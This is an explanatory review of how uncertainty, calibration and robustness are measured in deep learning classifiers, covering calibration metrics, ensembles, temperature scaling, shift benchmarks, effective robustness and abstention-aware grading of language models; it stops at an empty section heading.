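# Evaluating uncertainty and robustness in deep learning: metrics, shift benchmarks and fair comparison

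## What is being measured, and where the question came from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs by kind of animal or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. A neural network classifier computes one raw number, or logit, for each category, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. For K categories with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of category k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all K logits. The model predicts the category with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*.

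A softmax turns any logits into probabilities, so predictions made with 0.99 confidence are not necessarily right 99 times in 100. This matters when someone acts on the confidence, as when a hospital sends low-confidence scans to a radiologist. It matters more when conditions such as the scanner, the patients or the weather differ from those in the training data.

### Confidence, calibration and robustness

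Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions at confidence p are correct. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. Most of the networks they tested did not meet this standard. They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165, or 16.5 percentage points, while an older five-layer design had an ECE of 0.049. The miscalibrated networks tended to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that this happens because training can still improve a large network's score after it classifies nearly all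 its training images correctly, by pushing the probabilities closer to 1.

Calibration concerns averages, so even a useless model can be well calibrated. If nine in ten X-rays at a hospital are healthy, a program that answers "healthy, 90%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which patients need a second look. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore distinguish calibration from predictive uncertainty, by which they mean whether the confidence identifies the particular inputs the model gets wrong.

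In the plain sense, a model is robust if it keeps giving right answers when the data change. Lehmann and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean that calibration and uncertainty remain good after the change. A model can have good uncertainty without being robust in the plain sense. For example, if a road-sign classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% in fog and its confidence also falls to 60%, the rest of the car's software can still make sensible use of its predictions. A second classifier that stays at 90% accuracy in the same fog but reports 99% confidence is more robust and worse calibrated.

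Changed data come in two forms, which need different tests. *Shifted data* still belong to one of the model's categories, such as a stop sign seen in fog. A tester can count errors on such data and compare confidence with accuracy. *Unknown-class inputs* belong to none of the categories, such as a letter Q given to a digit classifier. No answer would be right, so a tester can only check whether the model's confidence drops. Papers often use "out-of-distribution" for unknown-class inputs and sometimes also for shifted data, which makes their results easy to misread.

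Uncertainty also has more than one source. A smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and more training examples will not settle which. Researchers call this noise *aleatoric* uncertainty. A 7 with a bar through it may be hard for a network to classify only because the training set contained few of them. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would resolve.

Much of the testing since 2017 has concerned a few standard remedies. *Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues brought into calibration work, divides all the logits by a single number T, fitted on validation data. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, while a T below 1 sharpens them. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On the CIFAR-100 network above, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013.

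A *deep ensemble* averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five networks. *Monte Carlo dropout* uses one network and averages many predictions, each made with randomly chosen units switched off. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derived this method as a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

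Ensembles and dropout are both meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, since networks that make similar predictions on the training data may differ where those data were sparse. Temperature scaling has no such mechanism because it applies the same temperature T to every input. However, it adds almost no computation or storage, while an ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much of both as a single network.

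### The workshop calls, 2019 to 2021

These lines of research came together in a series of workshops on uncertainty and robustness at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each year's call included the same warning that a network trained on handwritten digits may assign high confidence to pictures of cats, but the role given to testing changed. For the 2019 workshop in Long Beach, ICML (2019) listed eight topics, including calibration, robustness to corruptions, security and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, but did not list evaluation.

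The following March, Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Call for Papers*, named five areas that needed work, including benchmark datasets and protocols for measuring performance under distribution shift. The topic list gained a matching entry, "New datasets and protocols for evaluating uncertainty and robustness", which remained on the 2021 list. The 2021 description on ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* page called it "critical to dedicate substantial effort" to creating such benchmarks and to studying key applications. Two of that year's invited talks had evaluation or benchmarks in their titles.

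A call for papers describes the work its organisers want, so it is weak evidence of what a field actually does. But two years before the 2021 workshop, three of its seven organisers (Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Jasper Snoek and Sebastian Nowozin) had helped to write a paper of the kind they wanted.

### The 2019 study that set the pattern

That example was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). Guo and colleagues had assumed that validation and test data come from the same source, but Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained and tuned each method on ordinary data, then measured accuracy and calibration as the test data moved further from the training data.

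The comparison covered images, text and advertising records:

- For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they rotated the images or slid them sideways.
- For CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) and ImageNet (larger ones, 1,000 categories), they used 16 types of corruption, such as blur and other distortions, at five strengths each, which makes 80 altered versions of each test set.
- For Criteo, a set of 37 million online advertisements with a record of who clicked, they replaced some of the descriptive entries at random, in imitation of categories that appear and vanish over time.
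- For text, they trained on 10 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested on the other 10. They called these posts shifted, although by the definitions above they are unknown-class inputs.

They compared a plain single network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of 10 networks and stochastic variational inference (SVI), a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over each weight rather than a single value. They also tried variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or SVI only to the last layer. On the shifted photographs, these last-layer variants improved calibration little or not at all on CIFAR-10, and only last-layer dropout clearly improved it on ImageNet.

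Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew, but at very different rates. The table gives calibration errors from the study's appendix, across all the altered versions of each test set. The "upper quartile" columns show how a method performs under bad conditions, since a quarter of the versions gave an error above the figure listed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
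|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Temperature scaling worked as Guo and colleagues had claimed on in-distribution data and under slight shift, but it became less effective as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error rose from 0.049 at the median to 0.180 at the upper quartile, which was better than the unscaled network but much worse than the ensemble. On the advertising data, it did worse than the unscaled network.

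Ensembles held up best on the photographs, although dropout had a slightly better median on CIFAR-10. Their advantage appeared under the harsher corruptions. On Criteo, the best method depended on the metric. Dropout had the lowest calibration error, but ensembles had the best Brier score at most strengths of shift. The Brier score measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it rewards informative predictions as well as calibrated ones.

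On MNIST, SVI had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong rotation or translation. Anyone choosing a method by its clean score would have rejected it. However, SVI performed poorly on Criteo, and the researchers struggled to get it working on ImageNet or in text models. They concluded that the order of methods on MNIST is a poor guide to their order on other datasets.

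Inputs from classes absent from the training data were harder still. After training on digits, most methods gave high-confidence predictions for images of letters. In a test on DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more.

Size alone does not seem to explain why ensembles did well. Ten networks have ten times the parameters of one, so Ovadia and colleagues tested the effect of size by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in an image network) in their single networks and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain.

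The doubling test left the question open, and *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks across many designs, using 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models in addition to its own. Ensembles performed about as well on shifted data as would be expected of single networks with the same in-distribution performance. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and a single much wider network reached nearly the same Brier score, and their improvements were largely on the same images.

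The two findings are compatible. Doubling the filters of one particular network did not make it match an ensemble, but a single network that performs well enough on ordinary data can. Abe and colleagues do not dispute that an ensemble beats its own members, so the practical advice from 2019 still holds. They reject the explanation that disagreement among the members gives an ensemble a protection no single network could have.

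### What a 2025 re-test confirmed and changed

The 2019 study trained its networks from scratch, and its image shifts were all artificial. By 2025 many practitioners started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and continued training it on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) repeated the evaluation for this setting in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts: mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from other hospitals, retina photographs from other countries, and wildlife pictures from other places.

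Ensembles again did well, with better calibration than their members both under shift and on in-distribution data, whatever other correction the researchers applied. Earlier papers had disagreed on this point. The new finding was that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Size does not explain the difference, because calibration tended to get worse as models trained from scratch grew, and the same architecture was better calibrated with pretraining than without it. Ensembles of fine-tuned models had the best calibration overall.

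Ensembles fine-tuned from one shared model may not show the same gain. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that such networks tend to settle on similar solutions, which leaves little for averaging to improve. Roschewitz and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they drew their ensembles at random from classifiers built on four or five different foundation models.

Pretraining alone does not guarantee good calibration under shift, either. Lehmann and colleagues took 16 frozen image encoders, most of them pretrained, and trained only a final layer on each to classify satellite images. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, calibration error rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 under medium-severity simulated cloud, and was 0.403 after temperature scaling. Ensembles of five final layers helped only partly. The corruptions were artificial and severe (mean accuracy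 fell from 0.84 to 0.34), so the difference from the 2025 study may be due as much to the shifts as to the freezing. The results leave open whether fine-tuned encoders would also become poorly calibrated under these shifts.

Roschewitz and colleagues also gave a less negative assessment of temperature scaling. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data for fitting T, and gave each one a target of equal probability for every category. Adding about a tenth as many texture images as there were examples in the ordinary calibration set was enough to improve the calibration of single models under shift. With this addition, temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. For ensembles, the texture images often made calibration worse, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better.

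Averaging the members' probabilities helps to explain this. The highest probability in the average can't exceed the mean of the members' highest probabilities, so an ensemble is never more confident about an input than its members are on average. It is also usually more accurate than they are, so if each member is well calibrated on in-distribution data, the ensemble will be underconfident there. Shift tends to make networks overconfident, which partly cancels this underconfidence. The texture images probably work in a similar way, by flattening the probabilities in advance, so an ensemble that also uses them can end up underconfident.

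On several of the eight tasks, the corrections that helped most under shift made calibration worse on ordinary, in-distribution test images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same trade-off in single networks. Some recent pretrained models were underconfident on ImageNet, and their calibration error fell as corruption grew. Temperature scaling removed both the underconfidence and this advantage. For one model, EVA, it left calibration error under the strongest corruption 0.034 higher than it was without correction. The advantage also disappeared when they fine-tuned such models on skin-lesion images, where calibration error rose with classification error, as it usually does.

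A low calibration error on one shifted test set may therefore mean only that a model's underconfidence happened to match the size of that shift. Testing at several shift strengths, as Ovadia and colleagues did, makes this coincidence easier to detect, provided the results also include the in-distribution calibration error.

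## Choosing and computing the metrics

How much such a coincidence matters depends on what someone will do with the probabilities. A doctor who treats every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 10% needs probabilities near 10% to be accurate. A hospital that sends its 50 least certain scans each day to a radiologist only needs the confidences to be in the right order. A digit classifier that should reject letters needs lower confidence on letters than on digits.

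These uses call for different metrics, but a handful cover most purposes. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counted 82 major metrics for calibration alone, with about ten new proposals a year since Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper.

### The main definitions

Take a test set of n inputs. For input i, the model gives probability pᵢ(k) to class k, and yᵢ is the correct class. Lower is better for these three metrics:

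- *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ). It depends only on the probability given to the correct class. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.
- The *Brier score* is (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − oᵢ(k))², where oᵢ(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some papers also divide by the number of classes, which makes their scores look much smaller.
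- *ECE* is Σ_b (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|. The bins are ranges of confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width. Bin b holds n_b predictions, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b.

Other tasks need other metrics. In regression, where a model predicts a number such as tomorrow's wind power, the *continuous ranked probability score* adds up the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and a function that steps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. In selective prediction, where a model passes uncertain cases to a person, an *accuracy-rejection curve* plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share passed on. For detecting inputs from unknown classes, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unknown-class input gets lower confidence than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance level and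 1 is perfect separation.

The usual form of ECE measures calibration only for the class the model predicts. Lane distinguishes this top-label calibration from class-wise calibration, which concerns each class's probability separately, and full multiclass calibration, which concerns all the probabilities jointly. A scan classifier that predicts "benign" with 70% confidence may be right 70% of the time but divide the other 30% wrongly between infection and cancer. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs the probability of cancer, which top-label ECE doesn't check when the predicted class is benign.

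### A worked example

An invented classifier, the *two-level model*, makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 540 of these are right (90%). It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.60, and 260 of these are right (65%). A second classifier, the *constant model*, predicts the same labels but always reports a confidence of 0.80, the overall accuracy.

The Brier score and NLL below treat each prediction as a yes/no forecast of whether the predicted label is right. The Brier score is then the average of (confidence − r)², where r is 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

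| Metric | Two-level model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, two bins | 0.05 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1475 | 0.160 |
| NLL | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy after passing on 400 cases | 0.90 | 0.80 (on average) |

With two bins, the two-level model has a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so its ECE is 0.05. The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so these errors mostly cancel if a single bin holds all the predictions. Average confidence is then 0.81 and accuracy is 0.80, which gives an ECE of 0.01.

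The constant model has an ECE of 0, but so would a forecaster who knew the true rates and reported 0.90 and 0.65. The forecaster would have the better Brier score, 0.145 compared with 0.160 for the constant model. The Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a model can improve its ECE by discarding information.

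The choice of bins matters especially when confidences cluster on a few values, as they do when language models state their confidence in words. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's three most common ratings made up 85% of its reports. On a sample of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, its ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. The rise from 10 to 20 bins is 24%, although Dai and Wang describe the difference as up to about 13%. With 10 bins holding equal numbers of predictions, ECE fell to 0.051. The predictions were the same in every case, so ECE figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same bins.

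### Comparing models on equal terms

NLL needs no bins, but it can still rank models misleadingly. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) showed that the ranking can depend on the softmax temperature, a single number that can be fitted for each method. On ImageNet, test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of each image, worsened the log-likelihood of ensembles at the default temperature but improved it once each method used its best temperature. On several CIFAR networks, temperature scaling also removed most of the advantage of Bayesian methods over ordinary training, so the unscaled comparison had partly measured a fault that fitting the temperature can repair.

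They therefore recommend comparing log-likelihoods only after temperature scaling. When there is no validation set, they randomly split the test set in half, fit the temperature on each half, use it to score the other half, and average the results over five such splits.

This advice applies to in-distribution data. Fitting the temperature on shifted test data would hide the overconfidence that a shift test is meant to find, so for shift tests the temperature should be fitted on in-distribution validation data, as in Ovadia and colleagues' study. Anyone who plans to use a model without temperature scaling also needs its unscaled score.

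Even after scaling, log-likelihood mostly follows accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95 across Ashukha and colleagues' models. A better NLL may therefore mean only that a model makes fewer mistakes, so accuracy is worth reporting alongside it.

Some papers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Ashukha and colleagues point out that these AUROCs are not comparable across models, because each model makes different mistakes and the detection problem therefore differs. If a new version of a model corrects the old version's 100 most obvious errors and changes nothing else, the remaining errors are harder to spot, so AUROC may fall even though the model has improved. Comparing AUROC across models is fair when the task is to detect inputs from unknown classes, because the two sets of inputs to separate are the same for every model.

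One suggested way to compare models for selective prediction is to use accuracy-rejection curves in which every model rejects the same number of cases. With a fixed confidence threshold such as 0.9, the models would answer different numbers of cases depending on their temperatures.

### Estimating calibration error without bins

The worked example also shows how to measure calibration error without bins. The best possible recalibration of the two-level model replaces 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.60 with 0.65, which lowers its Brier score from 0.1475 to 0.145. This reduction of 0.0025 equals the model's squared calibration error, 0.05². No recalibration improves the constant model, whose Brier score of 0.160 comes entirely from lack of information.

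Earlier work had used this idea for squared error and NLL. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to other measures, including the absolute gap that ECE is supposed to estimate, by using a loss that depends on the original prediction. Each prediction contributes its original confidence minus the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) if recalibration lowers the confidence, and the outcome minus the original confidence if recalibration raises it. In the example, the average contribution is 0.95 − 0.90 in the first group and 0.65 − 0.60 in the second, so the estimate is 0.05.

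The correction affects this absolute measure only through its direction. Lowering 0.95 to 0.85 instead of 0.90 would give the same estimate, but moving the 0.60 group down instead of up would subtract that group's 0.05 and cut the estimate to 0.01.

The best recalibration is unknown in practice, so V-ECE learns an approximation. It splits the test set into five parts, fits a correction on four of them (temperature scaling followed by decision trees), and measures the gain on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. An imperfect correction removes less error than the best one would, so the estimate is on average at or below the true value. Binned ECE tends to be too high because it counts chance variation in each bin's accuracy as miscalibration, so it is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

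To test this, the researchers needed classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They took the predictions of 344 classifiers for tabular data, used a separate model to learn how often each prediction comes true, and drew new labels from those probabilities. They then compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on two-class problems and with four others on problems with 3 to 26 classes.

V-ECE was clearly the most accurate estimator with more than two classes. Its median estimate was about 72% of the true absolute error, and it overestimated the error in only 5–10% of trials, compared with 99% for the one established multiclass estimator in the comparison. V-ECE's advantage was smaller on two-class problems. Its median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error, but ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins was statistically as accurate, and a V-ECE variant with a simpler correction was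 slightly better. Estimates of squared error were much too low, at 37% of the true value for two classes and 30% for more.

V-ECE is most useful for multiclass problems, where binning all the probabilities jointly is impractical. Estimators that fit and score on the same data did better at ranking models by absolute error on two-class problems. The benchmark had no image or text classifiers, and its "true" errors depend on the model that supplied the labels.

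*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a theorem that any estimator of squared calibration error will be badly wrong on average for some data, however large the test set. Estimation is difficult when the gap between predicted probability and frequency varies erratically among nearly equal predicted probabilities.

Their own measure, rankECE, is for two-class problems and has no settings to choose. It sorts the predictions by probability, multiplies each one's error (outcome minus probability) by the next one's, and averages the products. In a calibrated model, positive and negative products cancel on average, while neighbours that are wrong in the same direction give a positive result. Like V-ECE, rankECE is on average no higher than the true value.

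### Weighting errors by their cost

Even a perfect estimate of calibration error would not show which model leads to better decisions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) works out the assumptions built into each metric about the losses from wrong decisions. Its simplest case is a yes/no decision such as whether to treat a patient. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c, so the best policy is to treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds c. If missing the disease is 99 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, c is 0.01.

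A benchmark has many users, each with a different c. One way to serve them all is to compute the loss at every c and take a weighted sum. If the model gives a healthy patient a probability f of disease, every user whose c is below f treats the patient and incurs a loss of c.

- With the same weight, 2, on every c, the total is ∫₀^f 2c dc = f², which is this patient's Brier score.
- With weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the total is ∫₀^f 1/(1 − c) dc = −log(1 − f), which is this patient's NLL.
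- Accuracy puts all the weight on c = 0.5, where both mistakes cost the same.

These results were already known, but Schneider and colleagues added a proof that no weighting produces ECE. A prediction's effect on ECE depends on which other predictions share its bin, whereas the loss from treating one patient does not depend on the predictions for other patients.

The two models in the worked example show why the weighting matters. Suppose a user can accept or reject each prediction, with a loss of c for accepting a wrong one and 1 − c for rejecting a right one. The two-level model gives a lower loss for any c between 0.65 and 0.90. The constant model gives a lower loss between 0.60 and 0.65 and between 0.90 and 0.95, where the two-level model's miscalibration leads to wrong choices. The losses are equal everywhere else, including at c = 0.5, so accuracy does not distinguish the models. The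 Brier score favours the two-level model because, when every c counts equally, its advantage in the middle range outweighs its disadvantage in the other two.

Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. NLL weights c = 0.01 about 25 times as heavily as c = 0.5, and its weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. The Brier score weights every c equally, which ignores any knowledge of the task, and accuracy assumes that both kinds of error are equally costly, which is rare in practice. They propose choosing a family of decisions and a plausible spread of costs, then averaging the cost over that spread. The resulting metrics are still proper scoring rules.

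They tested the remedy on ten classifiers and ten regression models, with five datasets for each group. Their metrics came closest to ranking the models in the same order as the decision costs, while most standard metrics had little or no relation to the costs of selective prediction or of picking the top few items from a list. This is weak support for the new metrics, because they were tested on the same kinds of decision they were built from.

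A case study on electricity trading was more independent. A wind-farm operator bids a day ahead only when the forecast is certain enough, and pays a penalty if production differs from the bid. The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare each metric's ranking of models with the ranking by actual payoff. τ is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. The median τ was −0.16 for NLL, −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for both of the researchers' own metrics. But the middle 90% of results included zero for every metric, and ran from −0.16 to 0.38 and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the researchers' two. The study gives good reason to doubt that standard metrics predict payoffs, but much less reason to trust the replacements. The researchers also report that their metrics agreed reliably with payoffs in credit approval and peer-to-peer lending, even where the real costs differed from those they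 had assumed.

The case against the Brier score seems overstated. Its equal weights are a sensible default when the costs to a benchmark's users are unknown. A fixed formula also makes papers comparable and stops researchers from choosing the weighting that suits their method. Someone who knows the costs of a decision should compute the cost directly, and someone who knows them roughly can average over the likely range, as Schneider and colleagues propose. For a general benchmark, it makes sense to report both the Brier score and NLL. They weight costs very differently, so if a method does better on both, that result depends less on either weighting.

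### Grading that allows "I don't know"

The same reasoning applies to a language model that can either answer a question or abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when it is uncertain.

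The 2025 paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The threshold t has the same role as c in the treatment example.

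This kind of test doesn't require the model to state probabilities. A tester can repeat it at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a version of the scheme on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each question stated a reward of t points for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Both give a model the same reason to answer or abstain, and the researchers later converted the scores to the penalty scale. They also tested a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question offered half a point for abstaining, which is equivalent to a 1-point penalty for errors, the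 safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved too.

Real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that scores well under stated rules may not abstain sensibly in ordinary use. The test did reveal the models' overconfidence. With rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

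## Choosing shifted test data, and whether its results hold in real use

The result of a shift test depends on the metric and the source of the shifted data. A tester can digitally alter existing images, collect new images for an old set of categories, or split real data by hospital, place or date.

### Three sources of shifted data

ImageNet-C, the best-known set of computed corruptions, consists of ImageNet test images altered with noise, blur, simulated fog and similar changes, like those in Ovadia and colleagues' study. Each image keeps its label and differs from the original only in the corruption, so any fall in accuracy comes from that corruption. Each change comes in several strengths, so the tester can also see how quickly a model gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. But the set covers only changes that someone could program, so the scenes, objects and camera angles stay the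 same.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) brings together 29 shifted test sets, including two well-known sets of newly collected images, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. ImageNetV2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. Only 113 of its 313 categories also occur in ImageNet, so a comparison between the two should use only those categories.

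A model may do worse on new images only because they are harder to classify or have more wrong labels. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, guarded against this by choosing test sets whose labels people had reviewed. They also cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. Even then, old and new images differ in many small ways, and the test can't show which difference lowered a model's accuracy.

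Test sets chosen for their difficulty need extra care. ImageNet-A contains only images that one ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks scored near chance on it, while stronger ones gained at least eight points for every point they gained on ImageNet. Rapid progress on such a set may mean only that newer models make different mistakes from the ResNet-50.

The third approach uses a change that really happened. WILDS is a collection of such datasets. In its iWildCam task, a model identifies animals in camera-trap photographs from new locations. Its FMoW task tests the model on satellite images from later years, and its Camelyon17 task tests it on tissue slides from a hospital that is not in the training data.

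*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) did the same for weather forecasting, translation and self-driving cars. The weather models trained on records from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test used records from May to July in snowy and polar climates. Single models predicted the type of precipitation correctly 66.7% of the time on in-distribution data and 44.5% on shifted data. Always guessing the most common type would have scored 37.9% and 30.0% respectively, so the models lost about half their advantage over guessing. Season and climate changed together, so this split does not show how much each contributed to the drop, although *Shifts* provides tools for dividing the data differently.

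Malinin and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model's predictions on shifted data are wrong. A model may handle many shifted inputs correctly, and it should be confident about those. In their precipitation test, disagreement among an ensemble's members was much better than plain confidence at telling shifted records from in-distribution ones (AUROC 0.84 compared with 0.66), but confidence was slightly better at identifying wrong predictions. A method that is better at detecting shift may therefore be the worse choice for deciding which forecasts to pass to a person.

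Test data should be chosen to fit the claim. Synthetic corruptions suit claims about a known disturbance, such as a blurred lens. A new test set collected in the same way as the original suits the claim that a benchmark score does not depend on the particular images in the test set. A claim that a diagnostic program will work at other hospitals requires data from other hospitals, preferably several, because a single one may be unusually easy or hard.

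### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a higher shifted accuracy does not show that a method has made a model more robust. Taori and colleagues separated the two effects with a measure they call *effective robustness*. They plotted the shifted accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models against their in-distribution accuracy and fitted a curve, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of in-distribution accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is then

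ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f).

Suppose the curve predicts a shifted accuracy of 64% for models at 76% in-distribution, and 71% for models at 82%. A model at 76% that reaches 66% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of +2 points. Another at 82% that reaches 71% scores 0. The second model is still the better choice for these data. The first model's score suggests that its training method improves robustness beyond what higher in-distribution accuracy would bring, so the method may be worth trying on a stronger model.

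A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same networks trained without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a model. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

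*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluated 204 models in 213 settings. Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor guide to robustness on newly collected images. The paper measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts. Among models that used special training methods or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Most methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while one trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its ImageNet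 accuracy predicted.

These correlations use scores averaged over many corruptions. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better. Training on artificially transformed images added 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. So synthetic changes can help in training, but an average corruption score cannot replace a test on natural shifts.

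Effective robustness also has a weakness, because its baseline curve is fair only for models with similar training data. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with 39 vision-language models, which learn from images and their captions. The vision-language models often did better on shifted images at the same or lower ImageNet accuracy, so a single curve did not fit both groups. For a model trained on images from across the web, ImageNet is not really in-distribution data, and the shifted sets may not be new. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale training sets may already include the styles used to test generalisation. A high score on sketches is still useful to someone who wants to classify them, but it is weak evidence that the model would handle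 a style it had never seen.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

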